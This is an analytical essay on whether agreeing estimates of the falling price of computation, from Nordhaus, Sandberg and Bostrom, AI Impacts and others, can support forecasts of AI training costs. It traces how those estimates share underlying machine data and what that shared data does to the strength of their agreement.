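# Can agreement between computing price trends be trusted for extrapolating AI compute costs?

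## What the estimates say and how forecasters use them

The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of machine arithmetic. It has fallen enormously since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s. In one dataset covering 1940 to 2014, the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, rises by about 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Several researchers have estimated the rate of this fall, and their estimates for recent decades are close together. Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) use these rates because training an AI system means paying for a very large amount of arithmetic. How far the agreement between estimates justifies extending the trend into the future is a separate question.

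### Units and conversions

Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The price of computation is its inverse, so a tenfold rise in price-performance means a tenfold fall in price. The inflation adjustment makes a modest difference over short spans. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 with the adjustment and 45% without it.

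Speed is harder to measure than price. The older measure is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic operation by the processor, such as adding two numbers or moving one. In an example from *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), a computer that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds rates 5 MIPS. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, disliked the measure and compared it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. MIPS counts a division the same as an addition, though division takes far more work, and counts an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers.

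Nordhaus needed a more uniform measure for a series that reached back to mechanical calculators, so an earlier draft of *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A machine's rating rises with the length of the numbers it handles and, slowly, with its memory. It falls as the machine's average time per operation increases, measured on a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. Nordhaus changed the unit's name between drafts. Later writers call it MSOPS (millions of standardised operations per second) and treat one MSOPS as roughly one MIPS.

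AI developers count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. A machine's speed is the number it does each second, written FLOP/s (or FLOPS in older sources). Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks FLOP/s per 2024 dollar for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Its figures assume 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about seven digits. Some sources use the peak speed given in a machine's specifications. Others time the machine on a benchmark such as LINPACK, which involves solving a large system of linear equations. Peak figures are higher, but if the gap stays roughly constant, as AI Impacts (2017) supposed, it doesn't affect the growth rate.

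MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert at a fixed ratio. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared the two in their 2008 roadmap to brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Across the machines with both ratings, FLOP/s grew as MIPS to the power of 0.89, so a tenfold gain in MIPS went with a roughly 7.8-fold gain in FLOP/s. A trend in one is therefore a decent but inexact guide to a trend in the other.

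Authors also report the rate itself in different ways: as annual growth, as a doubling time, or as the years that price-performance takes to rise by a factor of ten, the tenfold time. Two formulas connect them:

tenfold time = 1 ÷ log₁₀(annual growth factor)

doubling time = 0.30 × tenfold time

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the AI chip trend in several of these forms. Growth of 1.49 times a year is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. The reciprocal of the unrounded figure gives a tenfold time of 5.8 years, and multiplying that by 0.30 gives the doubling time of 1.7 years. Percentages are the form most likely to mislead. Growth rates of 55% and 80% a year sound similar, but their tenfold times are 5.3 and 3.9 years, and over 15 years they multiply price-performance by about 700 and about 6,700.

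### The AI Impacts comparison

The best-known statement that the estimates agree is *Trends in the cost of computing*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The page, posted in March 2015 and last updated in June 2022, compares four efforts to measure the long-run trend.

Nordhaus found average growth of 55% a year since 1940, and about 80% a year between 1980 and 2001. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted exponential curves and found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and LINPACK performance per dollar every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). When they fitted the MIPS data in 20-year windows, the most recent group of fits gave tenfold growth every 3.5 years.

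The third effort, Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), extended an existing MIPS series to 2014 and reported that the exponential trend had continued. AI Impacts then used the data to get rates of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years and about 3.5 in the first 14 years of this century. Last, AI Impacts also converted a short Wikipedia list of machines that could deliver a billion FLOP/s cheaply, each with its price.

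| Estimate | Measure | Tenfold time, recent decades | Tenfold time, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | MSOPS | about 4 years (1980–2001) | about 5 years (since 1940) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 3.5 years (latest 20-year fits) | 5.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s (LINPACK) | no estimate | 7.7 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 4 years (2000–2014) | about 5 years (since 1940) |
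| Wikipedia list | FLOP/s | about 3 years (1997–2015) | 3.9 years (1961–2015) |

AI Impacts concluded from this that all four efforts put the tenfold time for recent decades at 3.5 to 4 years, and that the MIPS-type estimates since the 1940s agree at 5 to 5.6 years. The table supports the second conclusion. The first slightly overstates the agreement, because the Wikipedia prices since 1997 fall by 5.7 orders of magnitude in 18 years, a tenfold time of 3.2 years. The Wikipedia list's figure is within the 3.5 to 4 year range only when measured over the whole period since 1961, and that figure relies on just two entries from before 1990. The list has also changed, and when AI Impacts revisited it in *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs*, using a 2017 version, the overall tenfold time looked closer to five years.

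The two long-run estimates for floating-point speed, 4 years and 7.7 years, do not agree. AI Impacts used the slower one because Sandberg and Bostrom based it on on the order of hundreds of early machines. It concluded that the long-run FLOP/s data are too sparse for a consistency check. This is a problem for AI forecasters, who need FLOP/s more than any other measure.

AI Impacts acknowledged other weaknesses. The recent rates come from different spans of years and different benchmarks, and only Muehlhauser and Rieber and the Wikipedia list have any data after 2002. Even those two may agree by chance. The first appears to cover only ordinary processors and to drop sharply in its last few years, while the second follows a smooth trend and switches to GPUs partway through. AI Impacts also called the Wikipedia list "dubious" after spending half an hour trying and failing to substantiate its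 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of any price the group could find. The four efforts were also not fully independent, since two of them drew heavily on Moravec's data.

### From a price trend to a training budget

The cost of training an AI system is the number of operations the training needs divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. A chip's operations per dollar are its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation (the share of the peak that a real workload achieves) and by the seconds of use, divided by the cost of that use.

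MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) estimates the cost of training a current frontier model. The training run takes about 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip, which peaks at 990 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at 40% utilisation and rents for about $1.50 an hour. The run therefore needs about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $105 million.

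If the training run stays fixed and only price-performance changes, a dollar buys 10^(15/T) times as much computation after 15 years, where T is the tenfold time in years. The table below uses three values of T that AI Impacts has published at various times: 4 years for recent decades, 7.7 years for floating-point speed over the long run, and 12 years for GPUs in the 2010s.

| Tenfold time | Growth per year | Computation per dollar after 15 years | Price of the $105 million run |
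|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 78% | about 5,600 times more | about $19,000 |
| 7.7 years | 35% | about 90 times more | about $1.2 million |
| 12 years | 21% | about 18 times more | about $5.9 million |

A hobbyist could repeat the run at the first price, but it would take a well-funded laboratory at the last. Because the tenfold time is in the exponent, estimates of 4 and 7.7 years, which differ by about a factor of two, lead to costs that differ by a factor of more than 60 over 15 years. A forecast of when something becomes affordable is less sensitive, because the waiting time is proportional to the tenfold time. The fall in price that takes 15 years at the 7.7-year rate takes just under 8 years at the 4-year rate.

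Forecasters routinely rely on this arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's summary, falling computation prices are one of three trends in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. Epoch AI's own forecasting model combines investment with hardware price-performance to calculate how much computation a developer could afford each year. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, observed that predictions about AI often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at about its usual rate.

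The rate at which computation gets cheaper matters less while spending is climbing steeply. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a range of 4 to 12 years for the price of computation to fall tenfold. The computation in the largest AI experiments was then growing about tenfold a year, so costs rose tenfold roughly every 1.3 years at the fastest price decline and every 1.1 years at the slowest (Carey's own figures, from a slightly different calculation, run up to 1.4). Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models is now growing 5 times a year and training costs 3.5 times, so cheaper computation still accounts for the smaller part of the expansion.

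Budgets cannot grow like that for long, though. MIT FutureTech calculates that on current trends, the computing bill for one frontier model would exceed world GDP by 2040. Once spending slows to what the returns can support, growth in the computation developers can afford for training depends much more on hardware getting cheaper. Whether the price of computation takes 4 or 12 years to fall tenfold therefore matters most in long-range forecasts.

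### A well-measured past and a continuing trend

Agreement between the estimates could support the claim that researchers have measured the past rate correctly, or the claim that the rate will persist. The evidence can be excellent for the first claim and poor for the second.

Measurement errors distort long-run trends less than short-run ones. Grace found that recent data on prices and speeds conflicted, and suggested that long-run charts look clean because points that are wrong by a factor of a thousand hardly matter on a line that climbs ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. In the Muehlhauser and Rieber series, an error of a factor of ten in one endpoint would move the tenfold time since 1940 from 5.2 years to between 4.9 and 5.6. Over the 14 years after 2000, the same error would move an estimate of 4 years to anywhere from 3.1 to 5.6. The long-run MIPS figure is therefore robust to such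 errors, but forecasters tend to quote the faster recent figure, which is much more sensitive to them.

Measuring past prices more carefully cannot settle the second claim. By Nordhaus's account, computing improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War. An observer in 1940 who knew that rate exactly and projected it to 2001 would have expected about a fourfold gain. At the 55% a year that Nordhaus measured for the period, the actual gain was more than 11 orders of magnitude. Growth can also fall short of a trend. Processor clock speeds rose exponentially for decades but stopped doing so in 2004, and Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that a projection of clock speeds in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, was far too high.

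Writers differ in how carefully they separate the past trend from the claim that it will continue. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded directly from their fitted curves that the trend would likely continue "for some unknown duration", with a tenfold improvement taking between 3.5 and 8.7 years. They were right to give a range, but they based it on how much the rate had varied in the past. Muehlhauser and Rieber reported that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but immediately added that it was unclear how much longer this could last, citing problems in chip manufacture.

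Nordhaus's recent rate covers 1980 to 2001, and Muehlhauser and Rieber's covers 2000 to 2014. Both give a tenfold time of four years, but the periods barely overlap, so neither estimate can confirm the other's accuracy. If MSOPS and MIPS are comparable, the agreement is some evidence that the rate held steady from one period to the next. That is more useful to a forecaster than confirmation of either estimate, but it rests on a single repetition, and the AI Impacts page that reports it also gives a tenfold time of 10 to 16 years for GPUs between about 2011 and 2017.

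## Tracing each estimate to its data

Every rate in the comparison was calculated from a list of machines, with a speed and a price for each. Most of the researchers who published the rates took these figures from an earlier list instead of measuring them, and that list's compiler had often copied them from an older one. Two studies by different people can therefore use the same entry for the same computer. Checking for this means tracing speeds and prices separately, because they may come from different sources, and going row by row where a compiler noted a source for each machine. The version of a study also matters. Nordhaus circulated drafts in July 2001, September 2001 and March 2002 before publishing his final article in 2007, and he replaced his main data source partway through.

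### Weik's surveys and Knight's formula

Martin Weik of the United States Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland published surveys of American digital computers in 1955 and 1961. The documented sources for the earliest electronic computers start with these surveys. In his 2002 draft, Nordhaus called them exhaustive and careful, and used them for machines from the ENIAC of the mid-1940s onwards.

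Weik recorded the characteristics of each machine. Kenneth Knight, of the research organisation RAND, turned such characteristics into a single speed for each machine. He published articles in the trade magazine *Datamation* in 1966 and 1968. According to The Shape of Code's blog post *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, which reanalyses them, the first covered 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and the second covered 63 from 1963 to 1967.

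Knight did not run a test program on all these machines. As Nordhaus describes the method, Knight collected the time each computer needed for five kinds of operation: fixed-point addition, floating-point addition, multiplication, division and logic instructions. He then worked out how often each kind occurs in practice, from 100 scientific problems on the IBM 704 and 7090 and nine commercial programs, such as accounting and inventory control, on the IBM 705. Weighting a machine's operation times by these frequencies gave its calculation time for a typical operation. Knight added the time spent on input and output, and gave credit for longer numbers and a larger memory. Nordhaus condenses the result to this:

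Knight's index ≈ 10⁶ × √[(word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)]

The formula shows what went into the index but is too rough to reproduce Knight's ratings. If everything a machine did took half as long, the formula would raise its rating by only 41%. Knight's full calculation used about 30 characteristics of each system and gave separate ratings for scientific and commercial work.

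Nobody can now check the underlying measurements, because Nordhaus found no trace of them. Knight wanted to test Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a computer's performance rises as the square of its cost. The Shape of Code refitted his published ratings for 1950 to 1961 and got an exponent of 2.38 for commercial work, reasonably close to Knight's 2.18. For scientific work it got 3.56, where Knight had reported 1.92, and no adjustment reconciled the two. Either the new analysis or Knight's contains a mistake, unless he used ratings very different from those he printed.

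Knight's cost figures are rents, since most users rented computer time in those years. He listed how many seconds on each machine a dollar would buy, but he did not say whether the figures came from customers or manufacturers. A manufacturer's quoted rent could be well above what a customer negotiated.

### McCallum's table, row by row

Later researchers mostly got Knight's ratings from a table in John McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*. The table lists 461 machines, each with a speed in MIPS and a reference, and gives prices for some of them. The references are specific enough to follow. For example, the ENIAC's is "Knight66-3", apparently its number in Knight's 1966 list.

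The first 50 rows cover 1944 to 1963. McCallum names Knight as a source in 46 of them, and as the only source in 30. For the remaining four machines (the NCR 304, CDC 160, Honeywell 800 and Burroughs 5000), he cites only issues of *Datamation* from 1960 and 1961, before Knight's articles appeared. But all 50 rows have a figure in the column for Knight's ratings, and the speed in MIPS is always that figure divided by a thousand. Every speed McCallum gives for a machine before 1964 is therefore on Knight's scale. He does not explain how he rated the four machines without a Knight reference, or how he reduced Knight's scientific and commercial ratings to one number.

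The prices also seem to trace back to Knight. Nineteen of the 50 rows include a monthly rent, and in ten of those the price is exactly 36 times the rent. For example, the UNIVAC I is listed at $25,000 a month and $900,000 to buy. In four more rows, the price is between 36.16 and 36.17 times the rent. Some unrelated machines also share oddly precise prices. The IBM 701 of 1953 and the CDC 1604 of 1960 are both listed at $1,229,575, and the NCR 315 and SDS 920 are both listed at $343,599.

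Such coincidences are hard to explain if these were real purchase prices, but they would be expected if McCallum had converted Knight's rounded rental figures into monthly rents and multiplied by 36. This is an inference, since McCallum does not describe his method. If it is right, many of the early "prices" are three years' rent, and both the price and the performance data for those machines come from Knight. The effect on a long-run trend would be small. If manufacturers typically sold machines for 48 months' rent, the early points would be off by 0.12 orders of magnitude, on a line that rises by about 14 orders of magnitude.

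After 1963, McCallum draws on a wider range of sources. He uses ratings attributed to Knight for several IBM models into the 1970s, along with comparisons to a reference IBM machine. He cites these comparisons to "CW", probably the newspaper *Computerworld*, with dates and page numbers. For the 1990s he relies mainly on results from SPEC, an organisation that times computers on a standard set of programs. Some of his personal computer prices come from *PC Magazine*.

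McCallum sometimes records more than one rating for a machine, and the ratings can be far apart. For the IBM 360/30, he lists 11.65 thousand operations a second under Knight's name and 36 thousand from another source. For the IBM 360/65, the rating under Knight's name is the higher one, at 1,061 thousand compared with 568 thousand from the other source. He gives each final figure a code number for its method but provides no key to the codes.

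The table also has fewer usable entries than rows, because a machine without a price cannot contribute to a price-performance trend. Only one of the 16 computers dated 1994 has a price.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford roadmap, that their estimates of computer performance come from McCallum's datasets, with two exceptions. The roadmap's MIPS and LINPACK rates are therefore based on two columns of the same table.

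### Moravec's list

The other much-copied list is by Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus borrowed. It gives each machine's addition time, multiplication time, memory, word length, cost and equivalent speed in MIPS. AI Impacts' *Computing hardware performance data collections* (2017) describes it as perhaps the oldest and best-known dataset of its kind. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec himself extrapolated past trends and predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s.

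Most of Moravec's own sources are unclear. Moravec (1998) charts 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*. He thanks a 1994 computer architecture class at New York University, and four of its students by name, for the data from 1987 to 1994. He credits nobody in the caption for the data before 1987, which covers most of the period.

The best evidence on those machines comes from Nordhaus, who tried to check their figures. In the July 2001 draft, he wrote that the figures for 1945 to 1961 "appear to have been drawn" from Weik's army surveys. He could not trace the figures for earlier devices, because the original publications did not explain them and his inquiries to their authors "produced no useful responses". With help from Eric Weese of Yale, he found at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. He found nothing reliable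 for the other eight, which included two of Konrad Zuse's early machines and several desk calculators.

In that draft, Nordhaus also used a 1999 dataset by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which may not have been independent of Moravec's data. Kurzweil's sources for a later chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include Moravec's processor list and his 1988 book *Mind Children*, along with computer histories and online chronologies. If the 1999 dataset had similar origins, some of Moravec's figures reached Nordhaus twice. Nordhaus averaged his sources where they differed, so a shared figure would also have counted double.

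The same possibility affects a check by Sandberg and Bostrom, who compared their MIPS trend with the Nordhaus draft and Kurzweil's 1999 data and found all three broadly alike. They noted that Nordhaus had relied partly on Moravec. If Kurzweil had too, the two sources they used for comparison drew on overlapping data.

### How Nordhaus changed his sources

AI Impacts was right to link Nordhaus's 2001 work to Moravec. In the July draft, which covers 107 devices, Nordhaus says the data draw heavily on Moravec, although he tested the newest machines himself.

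By March 2002, Nordhaus had lost confidence in Moravec's data. He reported in a draft that month that it had little documentation and that "some of it was inaccurate", so he set about checking everything against original sources. The draft covers 187 devices. He cites Weik and Knight as sources for the early computers and McCallum for the most recent ones. He kept Moravec's formula to link adding machines and computers, but used Knight's ratings for computers from around the Second World War until about 1975.

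The final article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), has 253 devices. Nordhaus again credits Weik and Knight for the early computers and McCallum for performance data through 2003, and says he evaluated newer machines himself. His main original contribution was performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, which he gathered with Weese. He considered the speeds and prices of 12 of them reasonably reliable.

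"Nordhaus" therefore refers to two different bodies of evidence. The 2001 draft has no documented source in common with Sandberg and Bostrom, who used McCallum. The published 2007 article shares McCallum with them directly, and Knight both directly and through McCallum. Its estimate is better checked and should normally replace the draft's, but it is less independent of Sandberg and Bostrom's.

The revision also gives a rough idea of how much the errors in Moravec's list mattered. Average growth since 1940 fell from 55% a year in the July 2001 draft to close to 50% in the 2002 draft, which lengthens the time for a tenfold increase from 5.3 to about 5.7 years. Nordhaus changed his performance measure at the same time, so the data corrections may account for only part of the drop.

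Unlike everyone else in the comparison, Nordhaus measures price as what a machine costs to use. He takes a yearly charge for interest and depreciation on the purchase price, spreads it over 2,000 hours of use a year, and adds an estimate of operating costs. The interest rate is 10% in all the versions that give one, but the depreciation rate falls from 30% in July 2001 to 20% in 2002 and 10% in 2007.

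This probably explains a discrepancy that AI Impacts left unresolved. In a 2015 comparison, AI Impacts noted that the price axis on Nordhaus's chart differed from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, and suggested that he had mislabelled it. Its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) repeated the warning and said the group had not had time to investigate.

Under the July 2001 assumptions, interest and depreciation come to 40 cents a year for every dollar of a machine's price. Spread over 2,000 hours of use, or 7.2 million seconds, that is about $0.00000006 a second. A second's use therefore costs about 18 million times less than the machine, a difference of 7.3 orders of magnitude. On this reading, the numbers on the axis are correct, but they are the cost of performing a million operations, whereas Moravec's are the cost of buying a machine that can perform a million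 a second. Dividing every price by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

### The Muehlhauser and Rieber series

In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published the series that Muehlhauser and Rieber later extended to 2014. AI Impacts says that Koh and Magee took their data largely from Moravec and added some of their own.

The Koh and Magee data have survived. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which reused them, reports that the data include citations to the original sources and identifies an online database where anyone can download them. The study also reports an error in the data for one machine, a 2001 Alpha Server, which Magee confirmed in 2009. The citations are consistent with what AI Impacts says about Moravec, since he could be the cited source for many of the older machines. A row-by-row count could show how many, as it does for McCallum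 and Knight.

AI Impacts marked Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, which extend Koh and Magee's, as not currently available, and noted in its 2017 list of datasets that the links appear to be broken. Koh and Magee published in 2006, so Muehlhauser and Rieber must have added at least the last eight years. Those years are more than half of the 2000 to 2014 period behind the recent tenfold time of four years.

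Only a chart remains, and AI Impacts apparently read the values at each end from it: roughly −0.7 in 2000 and 2.8 in 2014, as base-10 logarithms of MIPS per dollar. Misreading each value by 0.1 would change the time for a tenfold increase from 4 years to only 3.8 or 4.2. A more serious problem is that nobody can tell which processors the later points represent, where the prices came from, or why the line drops in its last few years.

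### The Wikipedia list

The Wikipedia list of cheap ways to reach a billion FLOP/s has the weakest documentation in the comparison. AI Impacts found that many entries had no citation and that the existing citations often lacked detail. The list doesn't appear to cite any of the other datasets, but it has so few references that this is only weak evidence of independence.

The rule for choosing entries also changes partway through. For recent years, the editors were supposed to list the cheapest single platform that could reach the target speed. For years when no single machine could, they added up the price of enough fast machines to reach it. An early entry can therefore be the price of a collection of computers that nobody ever assembled, and whose combined speed is theoretical.

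### Recent series for graphics chips

For newer chips, researchers turned to websites that catalogue hardware. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) has two datasets on GPUs. One takes peak speeds and prices from several Wikipedia pages about Nvidia and AMD graphics chips and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, with some dates and prices from other sources. The prices appear to be manufacturers' recommended launch prices, though AI Impacts checked only a few. The dataset leaves out many chips because they had no listed price.

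The other dataset comes from Passmark, a company that collects results from its own benchmark. AI Impacts used archived copies of Passmark's page of the most cost-effective GPUs and followed the chip at the 95th percentile of the top 50. The prices are those listed when each copy was archived, so an old chip can rise in the ranking because its price has dropped. AI Impacts could not tell where Passmark got its prices. The two datasets still use different speed measures and different kinds of price, so they are more useful as a check on each other than two lists of launch specifications would be.

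AI Impacts also observed that the recent entries in Wikipedia's history of computing costs seemed to overlap with the peak speeds it had already collected. Two of its estimates may therefore be based on some of the same chips. Their growth rates are very different, but this is possible even with shared data because the estimates cover different periods and use different criteria for including machines.

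Estimates can also depend on each other less visibly, through how researchers check for errors, and the group was unusually frank about this. Its researchers repeatedly got implausible results, searched for the cause and corrected it. They warned that any remaining errors were probably biased towards results "that we find believable". Anyone who already knows the accepted rate will look harder for mistakes in a result that departs from it. This can pull two estimates together even if they have no machines in common.

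Epoch AI's 2022 study of GPU price-performance also started from existing lists, combining data from Median Group, a small research organisation, with a dataset by Sun and colleagues. Coyle and Hampton (2023), economists at Cambridge's Bennett Institute, reused Epoch AI's GPU data in their study of computing progress. Similar GPU trends in the two studies therefore come largely from the same data.

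Coyle and Hampton took CPU prices from three hardware catalogues: Passmark, TechPowerUp and CPU-World. AI Impacts also used Passmark, but for GPU prices, so the entries should differ. Coyle and Hampton also thank Nordhaus for sharing his data workbook. Any figures they took from it would link their series to McCallum and Knight.

GPU lists are bound to overlap to some extent, because two companies make most of these chips and each model's peak speed follows from the manufacturer's specifications. The people who compile the lists can differ more in which chips they include and which price they use. A launch price, a current shop price and a used price can all be correct for the same chip.

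### Where the lines meet

AI Impacts tied two of its four long-run efforts to Moravec and suspected that the other two drew on similar sources. That division holds for the works it compared. McCallum does not name Moravec as a source for any of his first 50 machines, so the Oxford estimates and the 2001 Nordhaus draft seem to rely on separate compilers. But if Moravec took his entries for early computers from Weik, both estimates go back to the published specifications of many of the same machines, which Knight and Moravec converted into speeds by different formulas.

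The table sets out these links. "Untraced" means that the origin of the figures is unknown or undocumented.

| Estimate | Source of performance data | Source of prices | Overlap with other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, July 2001 draft | Moravec and Kurzweil; own tests for the newest machines. Early computers probably from Weik; eight of the 18 earliest systems untraced | Largely Moravec, converted to cost of use | Muehlhauser and Rieber, through Moravec |
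| Nordhaus, 2007 article | Weik, Knight and McCallum; own evaluations after 2003 | Not itemised in the article; converted to cost of use | Sandberg and Bostrom, through McCallum and Knight |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS and LINPACK | McCallum; MIPS before 1964 on Knight's scale | McCallum; before 1964 probably Knight's rents in many cases | Nordhaus's 2007 article |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Koh and Magee, reportedly mostly from Moravec; additions up to 2014 untraced | Same as for performance; additions untraced | Nordhaus's 2001 draft, through Moravec |
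| Wikipedia list | Mostly untraced | Mostly untraced | Recent entries seem to overlap with AI Impacts' peak-speed data |
| AI Impacts 2017, peak speed | Wikipedia pages on GPUs and Xeon Phi | Mostly launch prices from Wikipedia | Wikipedia list |
| AI Impacts 2017, benchmark | Passmark | Passmark; origin untraced | Shares a price supplier with Coyle and Hampton, for different chips |
| Epoch AI 2022, GPUs | Median Group and Sun and colleagues; their own sources untraced | Same as for performance | Coyle and Hampton |
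| Coyle and Hampton | Epoch AI for GPUs; ordinary processors untraced | Epoch AI for GPUs; Passmark, TechPowerUp and CPU-World for ordinary processors | Epoch AI; possibly Nordhaus, through his workbook |

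## Weighing agreement between estimates that share data

The four studies use overlapping data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. It would be strong evidence if each study had collected its own speeds and prices. A formula from research on expert forecasts gives a rough idea of how much the overlap weakens it.

### The effective number of estimates

Suppose that n studies estimate the same growth rate with errors of similar size, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they are identical. Averaging the n estimates is then only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

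effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For four studies with r = 0.7, the effective number is 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the typical error of a single one, but averaging these four would reduce it by only 12%. More studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 1.43 here.

The formula comes from the variance (expected squared error) of an average. If each estimate has variance V, the average of n independent estimates has variance V ÷ n, because their errors partly cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the upper limits on their precision tend to be "remarkably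 low".

Unanimous agreement is less reliable when errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

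Nobody appears to have measured r for the studies of computing prices, so 0.7 is only an illustration. *Accounting for sample overlap in economics meta-analyses* (Bom and Rachinger, 2024) gives a formula for how strongly two results covary when their samples share observations, which gives some idea of how much overlap would produce that value. The formula implies that r is the number of shared observations divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes. Two studies of 100 machines each would need to share 70 machines for r to reach 0.7. r would also be about 0.7 if one study covered 100 machines and another covered the same 100 plus 100 more.

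This calculation counts only shared rows. If two studies also measure speed with the same biased method, their errors will correlate even for machines that appear in just one of them. Research suggests that experts' forecasts are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models how shared information makes judgments alike. The earlier studies it cites found correlations from 0.60, among *Time* magazine staff forecasting advertising pages, to as much as 0.97 in sports forecasting. Forecasts agree partly because good forecasters track the same outcome, so the correlation between their errors, which the formula uses, could be lower.

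An average correlation of 0.7 is probably too high for the four efforts that AI Impacts compared, because only two of them clearly drew on Moravec. If the errors of those two have a correlation of 0.7 and the errors of every other pair have a correlation of 0.2, the average over the six pairs is 0.28 and the effective number of independent studies is 2.2. The four could plausibly be equivalent to anything from a little over one independent study to a little over two.

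Shared errors also make a group of studies look more accurate than it is, because the differences between their results reflect only the errors they don't share. At r = 0.7, the results would typically scatter by about 55% of their true error. An analyst who treated the studies as independent and calculated a margin of error from that scatter would get less than a third of the correct figure. Bom and Rachinger call this "spurious precision".

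### Which errors agreement can reveal

Two people who analyse the same list separately will usually get different answers if one of them makes a mistake in arithmetic or in fitting the trend. The Shape of Code found the discrepancy in Knight's result for scientific computing this way. Agreement therefore confirms the calculations even when the data overlap completely, but three kinds of error in the list itself would pass unnoticed into every study that uses it.

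Estimates that share price data also share its errors, including errors that change over time. If the person compiling the prices used manufacturers' quoted rents for early machines and discounted shop prices for later ones, part of the apparent progress would come from that switch, and everyone who copied the prices would find the same spurious progress.

A biased speed formula works in the same way. Moravec's formula uses only the times for addition and multiplication. According to the Shape of Code's *Maximum Adds per second for 1950s/early 1960s computers* (2026), arithmetic of all kinds made up 28% of operations in Knight's weights for scientific work and 17% in those of Arbuckle, an IBM manager. Many of the other operations moved numbers around or determined what the program did next.

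Even the time for an addition is ambiguous, because manufacturers often quoted one figure that included fetching a number from memory and another that left it out. Derek Jones, who writes The Shape of Code, compared the two for computers built before 1961 and found that including memory access cut the speed by about a factor of four. A list that left out memory access for early machines but tested later ones with complete programs would make the early machines look too fast, and so understate the progress since.

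The choice of machines also affects the estimated trend. In a January 1964 survey that Shape of Code analysed, more than half of the 228 computers listed were one of a kind, while ten models accounted for over 75% of all the machines built. A list with one row per model gives a unique laboratory machine as much weight as the IBM 1401, of which there were more than 5,000.

Other researchers deliberately select the most successful machines. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* follows Koh and Magee in keeping only those that set a record when they appeared. This helps researchers with incomplete data, who need to track only the leaders. But the best of a large group tends to be further above average than the best of a small one. If the number of machines on the market grows, the records can improve faster than the typical machine, and every study that uses the same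 records will include the same excess growth.

### Why the long-run rate survives

Errors like these would have to be enormous to change the long-run rate much. Nordhaus found that estimates of the earliest machines' performance differed by as much as a factor of three, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. Over 60 years at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, price-performance rises by 12 orders of magnitude. A threefold error at one end changes the estimated rate by about 4%, so the time for a tenfold gain changes from 5 years to 4.8 or 5.2. Over ten years at 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, price-performance rises by only one order of magnitude. The same error then changes the estimated rate by nearly half, and the time for a tenfold gain changes from 10 years to 6.8 or 19.

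An error at one end of the trend would have to be a factor of 1,000 to change the long-run tenfold time from 5 years to 4. At the long-run rate, that is like mistaking a machine from 1945 for one from 1960. The error would also have to affect most of the machines from that period, because one bad entry barely changes a trend fitted to hundreds of machines. Studies that copy data from each other can repeat an error, but one that large would be hard to miss.

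This is a strong answer to the worry about overlapping data, because independent confirmation matters most when each estimate is poor. If a single study can measure the rate since 1940 to within a few per cent, a forecaster doesn't need four studies to know that rate, and an effective number of 1.3 independent estimates is enough.

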